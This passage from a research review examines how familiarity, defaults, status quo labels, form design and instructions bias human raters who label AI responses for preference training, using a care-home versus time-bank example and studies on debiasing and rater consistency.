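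Large replications suggest that the effect of defaults may be smaller than early studies found. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated two classic experiments with 1,920 participants. In one, people imagined registering in a new state and stated whether they wanted to be organ donors. When "yes" was preselected, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 62.5% when "no" was preselected. The original 2003 study found 82% and 42%, so the effect appeared again but was only about a quarter as large in percentage points.

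The other experiment asked whether participants wanted to hear about future health surveys, and the default effect didn't replicate. Overall, 60.5% agreed when agreement was preselected and 61.1% when refusal was. The wording of the question mattered far more. When it read "Notify me", 91.7% agreed, but when it read "Do NOT notify me", only 28.9% ended up on the list. Some people may have overlooked the "NOT". Either way, fixing a confusing question matters more for developers than removing a preselected answer.

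Chandrashekar and colleagues also included a group with no default in the organ-donor experiment, and 69.7% of that group agreed to donate. The no-default condition is the natural model for a rating form, which would open blank and require the rater to choose before continuing. A developer could instead preselect F for half the raters and U for the other half, which would cancel the default effect on average, just as shuffling cancels the order effect. But the data would still include the preselected answers of raters who clicked through without reading, whereas a blank form at least requires them to select an answer.

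None of these experiments involved ratings of AI responses. The organ-donor result is perhaps the better guide to how much a default in a rating form would shift choices. But people may hold firmer views about donating their organs than about two chatbot answers, so the shift could be larger than 11 points.

### Options labeled as the status quo

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated the status quo effect in 1988 with a series of hypothetical decisions. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of these decisions in two preregistered studies with 311 and 316 participants.

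In one scenario, a safety commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer highways, and the participant picks one of four splits. The neutral version lists the four splits. In another version, the commission currently gives about 70% to cars, so one of the same four options becomes "maintain present budget amounts" and the other three become changes to the current split. Participants saw the options in random order, and only after correctly answering a question about the current situation.

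Three of the four scenarios showed a status quo effect, even though the options appeared in random order. In the budget scenario, the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.5 times higher when it was current practice than when it was a change from current practice. The effect also appeared for job offers and investment portfolios, though not every option reached significance on its own. A developer who shuffles F and U but leaves "the town's existing care homes" in one of them has therefore addressed the influence of order but not that of the status quo.

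The fourth scenario was about the color of a new car. The effect mostly failed to appear there, although the original study had found it for every color. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the color only requires telling the dealer and has no uncertain consequences. In the other scenarios, participants could still imagine downsides to switching that the text did not rule out. This is consistent with Nebel's genie example from the previous section, in which the offer removed the downsides of the transition. Part of the status quo effect seems to come from people inferring what a change would involve, and for elder care that inference is often correct.

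The rewording may contribute too. "Maintain present budget amounts" is shorter and simpler than "decrease auto program by 10% and raise highway program by like amount", so the status quo option is also easier to read. A prompt writer can avoid this by describing both arrangements in full, instead of one as a change to the other.

### Evidence from choice experiments

Environmental economists have collected much more data of this kind. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among options that differ in a few attributes, such as the number of caribou in a forest and the cost to each household. One option is usually the current situation. Economists give that option a constant that, like $f$ in the formula above, measures the preference for it that its listed attributes don't explain.

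The constant doesn't always indicate a preference for the status quo. *Choosing not to choose* (Barreiro-Hurle, Espinosa-Goded and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 95 papers containing 194 statistical models. Only 56 of the models showed a significant preference for the current situation, while 116 showed a significant preference against it and 22 showed no clear preference. The studies were about environmental policy, where many respondents presumably wanted something to improve. In AI ratings, a label such as "current version" won't necessarily help the response that carries it, because raters who are unhappy with the current version may mark it down.

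The review also found that status quo effects were more likely when options had more attributes, and less likely when researchers excluded protest answers, which come from people who reject the premise of the survey. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in choice experiments*, studied the effect of difficulty in two Canadian surveys about forests, with 519 and 192 respondents. The more attributes differed between the options, the more people chose the current situation. The odds of choosing it also rose between the first task and the last, by a factor of about 2.3 over eight tasks in one survey and about 1.4 over sixteen in the other.

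*Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* (Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and Mariel, 2017) likewise found that people chose the status quo more often when they faced more tasks. They chose it less often when each task offered more alternatives, perhaps because they were then more likely to find one they liked.

Both Canadian surveys always listed the current situation first, and Boxall and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led more people to choose it. If people satisfice as they tire, they should increasingly take the first option whatever its label. The rise in choices of the current situation over successive tasks could therefore be an order effect, a status quo effect or both. A rating job that always lists F first and calls it current practice couldn't separate the two effects either.

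Estimates can depend heavily on whether the constant is included. In the Alberta survey, Boxall and colleagues valued a caribou conservation program at −$258 per household a year when they counted the constant as a real preference, and at +$57 when they left it out. A developer faces the same choice about $f$, which can include considered reasons as well as bias.

In *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, Lanz and Provins (2015) tried to find out which of these status quo choices reflected real preferences. They surveyed 1,517 customers of an English water company. The customers first said how satisfied they were with each part of the service and whether it affected their daily lives, and then each made twelve choices. They chose the current service 60% of the time, and 14% chose it all twelve times.

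For single choices, preferences explained most of the tendency to choose the status quo. The model predicts that the status quo share would fall from 60% to about 7% if everyone were dissatisfied, cared about every part of the service, and were offered the largest improvements for free in both alternatives. But finding the exercise complicated raised the probability that someone chose the current service every time by 6 percentage points, and feeling that they lacked information raised it by 10. Neither is a reason to value the current water supply.

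Lanz and Provins conclude that these unbroken records come mainly from difficulty and context, but preferences play a larger part in their simulation than that conclusion suggests. If every customer had been dissatisfied and affected by the service, the share with an unbroken record would have dropped from 14% to about 4%. So a developer who finds a rater choosing the conventional answer in every pair has reason to ask why, but not to delete the rater's work. Asking raters beforehand what they know and like about each arrangement, as the water survey did, would help separate those who are content with care homes from those who are confused.

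In *Dispersion-induced status quo bias in pivot-designed choice experiment*, Cevenini, Notaro and colleagues (2026) varied the fallback option for 202 Italian tuna fishers choosing among fishing trips. In six tasks the fallback was "your usual trip", with the fisher's own costs and catches filled in. In the other six the alternatives were the same, but the fallback was staying at home. The fishers chose the usual trip 41% of the time and staying at home 25% of the time.

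This comparison changes more than the wording, because a day at home is different from a usual trip and, to a keen fisher, usually worse. Cevenini and colleagues found that when the fallback was the usual trip, fishers chose it more often the more the alternatives differed from it, but they found no such effect when the fallback was staying at home. A rater who compares F with U may similarly lean toward the arrangement they know when the other is very different from it. Giving raters a fallback other than the familiar option might weaken this tendency, although nobody seems to have tried it with AI responses.

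### Hiding labels and authorship

Many labels in a rating task are of no use to the rater, so a developer can remove them. *PARIKSHA* hid the names of the models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did the same in a check on 150 prompts, and showed three raters responses labeled "Response A" and "Response B" in random order.

Some direct evidence shows that labels influence people who rate AI text. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* told raters, falsely, that 85% of people believed one of the two systems was better. Raters chose that system in 47% of comparisons, compared with the 25% that the researchers calculated for random choice. Another group read something irrelevant about one system, for example that it liked to eat oranges and apples, and chose that system 35% of the time. Merely mentioning a system may therefore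 account for some of the effect, and its supposed popularity for the rest. A label such as "Most users prefer this version" would probably have a similar effect, and it would tend to favor the conventional response, which is likely to be the popular one. The study tested real model names only on AI judges, so it doesn't show how much a famous name sways human raters.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) offers a good design for measuring a label's effect. Its raters compared advertisements placed in chatbot answers, using the same pairs and the same interface with and without a label, in random order. The label's effect is the change in preferences between the two conditions. When the researchers repeatedly split the data in half, the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. This high reliability doesn't rule out an effect, because a bias that most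 raters share is also highly reproducible.

Even with labels hidden, a rater who uses one chatbot every day may recognize its headings and turns of phrase. The developer also can't remove a status quo that is part of the user's question without changing the question. If a town asks what to do about the two care homes it already runs, a good answer has to take them into account. In such cases, the developer can use the swap from the previous section and write as many prompts about towns with a time bank as about towns with care homes. The reward model would then be less likely to associate care homes with being the established option.

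Removing cues about authorship may also increase familiarity bias. A rater who can't evaluate the time bank may use the author's name or expertise as evidence, sometimes sensibly, and may rely even more on familiarity without it. This is speculative, but it would be easy to test by hiding authorship for half the raters and comparing how often each half chooses the more familiar response.

### Ties, "neither" and "cannot judge"

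Developers disagree about whether the form should let raters avoid choosing between F and U. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters would commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Raters could decline to choose only by marking "neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs in which both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters who were forced to choose still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing responses picks up finer distinctions than a five-point score. That may well be true, but a shared tendency to settle near-ties in favor of the familiar answer would produce the same agreement.

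Their filtering could then strengthen that tendency. They averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if the average rounded to zero, which happened in 22% of cases. If all three raters have only a slight preference, the pair is kept only when they are unanimous. If each rater independently picks F 59% of the time because it is familiar, the three agree on F in about 20% of such pairs and on U in about 7%, so F wins 74% of the pairs that remain. The arithmetic is the same as for inconsistent pairs, but with $f$ tripled.

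A tie option keeps meaningless preferences out of the data when neither response is better. In *PARIKSHA*, raters could choose a single tie option that covered both "equally good" and "equally bad". When both responses contained made-up facts, people chose a tie in 47% of cases and still picked a winner in 53%, while the AI judge picked a winner in 87%. Separate options for "equally good" and "equally bad" would have been better still, since a developer would want to train on the good pairs and discard the bad ones.

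However, raters differ widely in how often they declare ties. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, reports tie rates from 0% to 25.7%. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and the study suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But a rater might also declare ties because they see merit in options that the rest of the group dismisses, in which case their low agreement with it would not be a fault.

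A third answer option, "I cannot judge this response", matters most for familiarity bias. It differs from a tie because the rater has no view on whether the responses are equal. Suppose 100 raters see F and U. Seventy can evaluate both and split evenly. The other thirty don't understand how a time bank would work, and if the form forces them to choose, 24 pick F and 6 pick U, so F wins 59 to 41. If those thirty can say that they cannot judge, the count is 35 to 35, which removes the advantage F gained from their uncertainty.

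The same button can also do harm, because pressing "cannot judge" is quicker than working out whether a time bank could cover the night shifts. If 15 of the 35 raters who would have ended up choosing U also press it, the count becomes 35 to 20, and F's share rises to 64%. The water customers who chose the current service every time because they lacked information were avoiding a judgment in a similar way, but their answers counted as votes for the status quo.

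Which of these happens depends on who uses the button and what the developer does next. If the developer drops every pair that many raters couldn't judge, proposals like the time bank will disappear from the training data, and the reward model will have to score them without guidance from people. It would be better for the form to ask which response the rater couldn't judge and what was missing, so that the developer can send the pair to someone who knows the subject or back to the same rater with more information. The developer can also compare how often raters say they can't judge familiar and unfamiliar responses. This would show how much of the preference for F comes from raters being unable to evaluate U, which random order and a blank form can't show.

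## Instructing raters to consider unfamiliar options

Shuffling the responses and leaving the form blank don't change how a rater thinks about the two proposals. Instructions might, and they cost little to add. A developer could use four kinds against familiarity bias:

- A warning tells raters that the bias exists: "People tend to prefer arrangements they already know."
- An appeal asks for a result: "Judge both proposals fairly."
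- A task gives raters something to do before they choose, such as writing down the advantages of the time bank and then those of the care homes.
- Training lets raters practice on sample pairs and tells them after each one whether they judged it well.

Psychologists have tested all four approaches on other biases. Direct evidence from preference labels covers only training and question wording, and it comes from a study that wasn't about familiarity.

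### Asking for fairness or giving a method

Asking raters to be fair will help only if they could judge fairly by trying harder. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) contrasts two explanations of confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. One is that people believe what they want to believe, so they need better motives. The other is that they want the truth but don't think of how things might be otherwise, so they need a better method. The second explanation seems more likely for paid raters, who gain nothing by favoring care homes.

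Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested both remedies in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. In earlier experiments of this kind, participants had rated studies that agreed with them as better, and their views had become more extreme whatever they read. Lord and colleagues told one group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

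Telling people to be fair did not change the bias. According to Stafford, the question removed it completely. In the other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair.

The question is easy to adapt for raters. Suppose response U mentions a town where a time bank reduced hospital admissions, and a rater dismisses this because one town proves little. The rater would ask themselves whether they would have dismissed the same result if it had come from a care home. A rater who applies the same standard to both options can still prefer care homes.

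*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a more recent test, was less encouraging. It is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. It compared considering the opposite, teaching people about the bias, and appealing to social norms. Participants in the control group preferred to read material they agreed with and also judged it more favorably. None of the techniques significantly reduced the bias in their judgments. The appeal to social norms did make people less selective about what they read, but raters don't choose which responses they see. This null result deserves more weight than the 1984 result because the researchers committed to their analysis in advance, though it doesn't prove that considering the opposite is useless.

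Neither experiment closely resembles a case of familiarity bias, because the participants held strong opinions about the death penalty, whereas a rater may have no opinion about time banks.

### Query theory and the light bulb experiments

Query theory gives a reason to ask raters for the advantages of the unfamiliar option first. According to the theory, people construct a preference while answering, by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "What is good about the care homes?" and "What is good about the time bank?" The reasons they recall first make others harder to recall, so the first question produces more reasons and has more influence on the choice. The preference they construct therefore depends on how they are asked.

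*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) used the theory to explain why people stay with a default. It cites earlier experiments in which people priced objects. Sellers tended to think first of reasons to keep the object, and buyers of reasons to keep their money. When the experimenters reversed the order of these thoughts, the usual gap between the two groups' prices could disappear.

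In all three of the researchers' own experiments, participants imagined that a contractor had just remodeled their home and installed 18 light bulbs. In one version, the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total, and the contractor offered to replace them with efficient fluorescent ones costing $54. In the other version, the fluorescent bulbs were already in place. The contractor charged no labor for switching.

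In Experiment 1, 190 people listed their thoughts before choosing, and then marked each thought as for or against one of the bulbs. When incandescent bulbs were the default, 43.8% chose them, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. People also listed more thoughts that favored their default, and listed them earlier. Dinner and colleagues measured the order with a score between −1 and 1:

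$$\text{Order} = \frac{2\,(m_N - m_D)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of thoughts, $m_D$ is the median position of those favoring the default, and $m_N$ is the median position of those favoring the alternative. A person who lists two thoughts for the default and then two for the alternative has medians of 1.5 and 3.5, and so scores 1.

In Experiment 2, people did the listing after they chose, so that the researchers could time the decision. Among 126 people, 46.5% chose incandescent bulbs when they were the default and 23.6% when they were not. The faster half chose the default 56.9% of the time and the slower half 62.3%. This difference was not significant, so there was no sign that people accepted the default to save time. In both experiments, people who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes chose the default no more often than others did, although people may not notice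 or admit such an influence.

These two experiments don't show that the thoughts caused the choices, because people may think of reasons for an option they already prefer. In Experiment 3, Dinner and colleagues therefore controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. Another 126 people listed reasons for one bulb (including reasons against the other), then reasons for the other bulb, and then chose. The default effect was 39 percentage points when reasons for the default came first, and 7 points (not statistically significant) when they came second.

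Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminated the default effect, but it may only have offset it. When everyone began with reasons for their own default, the default and the listing order pushed in the same direction, so the 39 points include both. When everyone began with reasons for the alternative, the two pushed in opposite directions. If the default is worth $d$ points, the listing order is worth $o$ points, and the two simply add, then

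$$d + o = 39 \qquad d - o = \pm 7$$

If the remaining 7 points favored the default, $d$ is 23 and $o$ is 16. If they went the other way, $d$ is 16 and $o$ is 23. The first solution matches the default effect of about 23 points in each of the earlier experiments, where nobody controlled the listing order.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found some evidence that such influences add. They studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimates toward it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive.

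The difference between removing and offsetting a bias matters for a rating protocol. Having raters always list the advantages of U first could cancel the familiarity bias in one pair and overcorrect for it in another, as could always placing U first on the screen.

The sample was also small, with about 31 people in each of the four groups in Experiment 3, so each default effect has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Dinner and colleagues don't report a test of whether the effects of 39 and 7 points differ. The difference is borderline significant by a rough calculation from their statistics, if both effects favored the default.

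A larger replication would help. In June 2023, Chambers accepted in principle Yam and Feldman's plan for one with 1,500 participants (*Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, 2023), but no results seem to have appeared since. Yam and Feldman argue that bulbs already in the ceiling are a status quo rather than a default, and their design varies the two separately. The effect of the installed bulbs will probably replicate, since Xiao and colleagues reproduced the status quo effect in three of four other scenarios. The effect of listing order is less certain.

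An installed bulb gives people an obvious place to start thinking. Raters comparing F and U have no such starting point, so familiarity itself would have to determine which question they consider first, perhaps because thoughts about care homes come to mind more readily. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does. A developer could check by asking some raters to write down their thoughts before choosing, then calculating the order score with F in place of the default.

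Listing reasons also can't give raters knowledge they lack. Someone who has never heard of a time bank has to take its advantages from the response, and may find only one. A rater with one weak reason for U still can't evaluate it, which is probably a bigger problem than any distrust of U caused by the difficulty of finding reasons. Psychologists have long reported that people trust a conclusion less when reasons for it are hard to recall, but Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can explain some 200 significant results of this kind, and the only registered replication fits that view.

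### Warnings and overcorrection

Schwarz et al. suggest that ease of reading influences people because they don't notice where the feeling of ease comes from. If so, a warning might help them discount it. A warning could also help them discount a liking that comes from repeated exposure. Whether raters of AI responses would do this is unknown, but some research has tested warnings about other influences.

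In a survey experiment, researchers warned some American partisans about the risks of relying on a party's position when judging policies. When participants read that Republicans in Congress supported a policy, the warning reduced the influence of this information by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans. Among Democrats, the reduction was 6 points and marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect.

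A party's position is also easier to set aside than familiarity, because people can see it on the page. A rater who feels that the care-home proposal "makes sense" cannot tell how much of that feeling comes from the argument and how much from having heard it before. The rater has to guess the size of the bias and may overestimate it.

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) found such an overcorrection. They exposed participants to certain personality traits in a seemingly unrelated task, then asked them for a judgment to which those traits were relevant. Participants who weren't reminded of the first task leaned toward the traits they had seen, while those who were reminded leaned the opposite way. A rater who has just read that people favor the familiar might likewise rate care homes lower for being ordinary.

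### Training with feedback

In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single training session could reduce several biases, and that a computer game with practice and personal feedback worked better than a video. A later field experiment tested whether such training carries over to work that doesn't look like a test. In it, 290 graduate students had one training session either before or after solving a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They weren't told that the case was part of an experiment. Students trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

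Training has also worked on professionals. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced confirmation bias in an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country.

Results from education are weaker. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) pooled 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. In an article about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the team describes modest benefits overall and almost none for confirmation bias. Games did better than lectures. Much longer teaching can have larger effects, though few developers would send raters on a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 397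 undergraduates in critical thinking and other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class reduced four errors, including honoring sunk costs and inferring causation from correlation, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least 16 months.

None of these programs trained people to resist familiarity, which would be hard because feedback requires a right answer. A teacher can show that a correlation doesn't establish a cause, but there is no answer key for whether care homes are better than a time bank. Raters could practice on pairs that do have a right answer. For example, they could compare the stock and fresh wordings of the time-bank proposal, which should tie. They could also compare two responses after a writer has removed the plan for night shifts from one, in which case they should prefer the complete response. A developer could include this practice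 in the early batches of a labeling contract.

### What changed preference labels in a driving game

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; since revised) provides the most direct evidence that wording and training can change preference data. Raters in the study compared paths taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The raters had learned these rules and played the game.

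Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted raters to choose the way a training algorithm assumes they do. One assumption, partial return, is that people prefer the path that collected more points. Another, regret, is that they prefer the path with better decisions. In the paper's lottery example, a winning ticket is better than a losing one under partial return, but buying any ticket was a mistake under regret. A third assumption, change in expected return, is that people judge a path by the points collected plus how promising the vehicle's final position is.

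The researchers tried three changes to the procedure. First, they displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling raters to use the number. Second, they taught raters to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback. Third, they changed the question from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to one asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

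| Change | Intended basis for choosing | Raters given the change | Shift in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 | Significant |
| | Regret | 43 | Significant |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Significant |
| | Regret | 10 | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | Significant |
| | Regret | 10 | None |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Small but significant |
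| | Regret | 9 | Not significant |
| New question, game with chance events | Expected return | 10 | Not significant |
| | Regret | 10 | Not significant |

Showing raters the number worked for both quantities, but developers can't do this in practice because they would have to already know what raters value to calculate it. Training worked for both too, but the trained raters also saw a reworded question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

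When raters learned the method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a game about a spaceship, training for regret no longer had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Raters trained to calculate regret reported more difficulty focusing and following the method than those trained to add up points. Untrained raters also chose largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. Fatigue is a concern for chatbot ratings, where a rater would practice on a few subjects and then apply the method to hundreds of others.

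Rewording the question had weaker and sometimes unexpected effects. In the game with chance events, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to shift choices toward expected return. Choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did shift significantly toward regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to test how raters interpret it.

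Each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated each person's dozens of judgments as separate observations. A few people with unusual habits could therefore have influenced the results. The raters also judged paths in a game with known rules, and the aim was to match an assumed model of preference. The study shows that instructions can change preference labels, but not that they can reduce familiarity bias.

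For elder care, the closest equivalent to a new question would be to ask raters "Which proposal would leave residents better cared for?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?" This leaves less room for personal taste, but a rater who can't picture how a time bank would work may still choose care homes.

### Favoring novelty and pleasing the developer

An instruction that tells raters to favor new ideas may simply replace one bias with another. In the formula from the previous section, let $n$ be the push toward the unfamiliar response. With position balanced, the log-odds that F wins are

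$$\Delta q + f - n$$

If the responses are equally good, with $f = 0.35$ and $n = 0.6$, F wins 44% of the time instead of 59%. The data now favor U slightly, although neither response is better. If raters had no familiarity bias for a pair, the same push would reduce F's share from 50% to 35%. Since $f$ varies between pairs and raters, no single push can be right for all of them.

Raters may also choose U to please the developer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgment to teach it desirable norms. A rater who learns that the developer wants a less conventional chatbot could do the same. The labels would then record the rater's guess about what the developer wants, and a survey of how the raters chose would still appear to show that the instructions had worked.

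Some evidence suggests that a task can do more than invite this kind of compliance. Lord and colleagues point out that asking participants to be fair put more pressure on them to give the desired answer than asking them to consider the opposite, yet it reduced bias less. If participants had only wanted to please the researchers, the appeal to fairness should have worked at least as well. The consider-the-opposite question also didn't hint at which side should win, and instructions for raters can avoid such hints too.

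A short balanced instruction for the elder-care pair might read:

> These two proposals describe different ways to care for a town's elderly residents. You may know one arrangement better than the other, but being well known or new is not in itself a reason to choose a proposal. Starting with the proposal marked "first", write one way each proposal could help residents and one way it could fail. For each reason, ask whether you would give it the same weight if it applied to the other proposal. Count any costs, risks and disruption you can name. Which proposal would leave residents better cared for? You can also answer "about equal" or "I cannot judge". If you cannot judge, say what you would need to know.

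Software would mark F as "first" for a random half of the raters and U for the other half, independently of the order in which the responses appear on the screen. This prevents the listing order from favoring either response overall and shows how much that order matters. If F wins 60% of the time when raters start with F and 52% when they start with U, the 8-point gap comes from the order in which they thought about the proposals. Neither figure is the raters' true preference, because they constructed their preferences while answering.

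Raters following the second paragraph give a weakness as well as an advantage, so the wording doesn't imply that U must have hidden merits. The third paragraph allows considered caution about an untested scheme. For example, a rater can choose care homes because nobody has promised to cover the night shifts.

Balanced wording may still push raters toward U, so the developer also needs control pairs in which the unfamiliar proposal is clearly worse. A writer could prepare two versions of each proposal, one sound and one with the same serious flaw, such as no night cover. Some raters compare a sound F with a flawed U, and others a flawed F with a sound U. If the flaw lowers quality by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the sound versions are equally good, the formula gives these results:

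| Instruction | Sound F beats flawed U | Sound U beats flawed F |
|---|---|---|
| None ($f = 0.35$) | 79% | 66% |
| Push toward novelty ($n = 0.6$) | 68% | 78% |
| Familiarity bias removed | 73% | 73% |

The push toward novelty leads raters to accept the good unfamiliar proposal most often (second column), but they also accept more bad ones (first column), so a developer needs both columns to judge an instruction. A fall in the first column doesn't by itself prove overcorrection, since removing the bias also lowers it from 79% to 73%. If the instruction works, the two columns should move closer together without crossing. If both rise, the instruction has probably made raters more careful, and if both fall toward 50%, it has probably tired or confused them.

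## Time, information and discussion before rating

A rater who is told to judge the time bank fairly may not have an opinion about time banks yet. A developer could help the rater form one by providing more time, information, simulated experience or a discussion with other people. Most experiments on these methods measured what people would pay for water taps, vaccines or new products. In several, people's answers became more consistent, but support for the new option often did not increase and sometimes fell.

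### Opinions that form during the question

Psychologists have long doubted that people have a complete set of preferences in advance. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while answering. One sign is that equivalent questions can produce opposite answers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson added that people adapt how they choose to the task, for example by comparing options only on the most important feature when time is short.

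A rater who reads about the time bank might notice that it is cheap and that nobody has promised to work nights. A rater who compares it with care homes may sincerely base the decision on the night shifts, while one who scores it alone may just as sincerely think more about the cost.

A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. The idea comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers in different years were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) examined the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes, partly because people with real attitudes can also give different answers at different times.

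A constructed preference partly reflects what the rater cares about, such as night cover, but a non-attitude does not. Both can be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that changes in preference during a decision had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

### Consistency tests on AI ratings

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for both problems in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100.

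The first test compared the scores one person gave to very similar items. If a difference of 15 points or more counts as inconsistent, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to faults such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how often raters lack an opinion.

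For PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts, they used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs illustrate different problems:

| Request | Mean rating, version A | Mean rating, version B | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 | 49 | 22% |
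| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 80 | 65 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on both. For the app, their differences canceled out, so a developer who averaged enough raters would get nearly the same result from either wording. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and more raters wouldn't correct that. Familiarity bias resembles the reactor case, since most raters lean the same way. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some people may have had a reason to find "ignoring alarms" more alarming than the other version.)

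Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the effects in their appendix are smaller. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, almost 19% of the prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two.

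The more consistent half of the raters saw more harm than the other half, by an average of 13.2 points. Because the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

This analysis also measured consistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything in a serious theme near 100 looks consistent. This may explain part of the gap between the halves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

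### Why a consistent rater can still be biased

Retesting checks whether a rater's answers stay the same, so a rater who always picks care homes because they are familiar will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a rater can consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" even if the developer meant something else.

Economists have studied this possibility as "coherent arbitrariness". In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last digits of their social security numbers. Students with high digits offered much more than students with low ones, but students still offered more for the better of two wines. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues therefore separate "consistent but arbitrary"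 values from values that people discover through experience.

A small change to the Bradley–Terry model shows how consistency and bias can come apart. Let $\lambda$ measure how steadily a rater follows their own leanings:

$$\ln\frac{P(F)}{P(U)} = \lambda(\Delta q + f)$$

Suppose the responses are equally good (quality difference $\Delta q = 0$), the familiarity bias $f$ is again 0.35, and $\lambda$ starts at 1. If each judgment is an independent draw, a rater gives the same answer twice with probability $P(F)^2 + P(U)^2$.

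| Protocol | F wins | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rating ($\lambda = 1$, $f = 0.35$) | 59% | 52% |
| Steadier raters, same bias ($\lambda = 2$, $f = 0.35$) | 67% | 56% |
| Bias removed ($\lambda = 1$, $f = 0$) | 50% | 50% |

Steadier raters follow their bias more reliably, which increases F's lead. Once the bias is removed, raters become less consistent because they have no other reason to prefer either response. A developer who chose the protocol with the highest retest agreement would therefore choose the second row, which is the worst of the three for U. Consistency is still worth measuring alongside the direction of the choices, because when one response is better, steadier raters choose it more often.

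### A night to think

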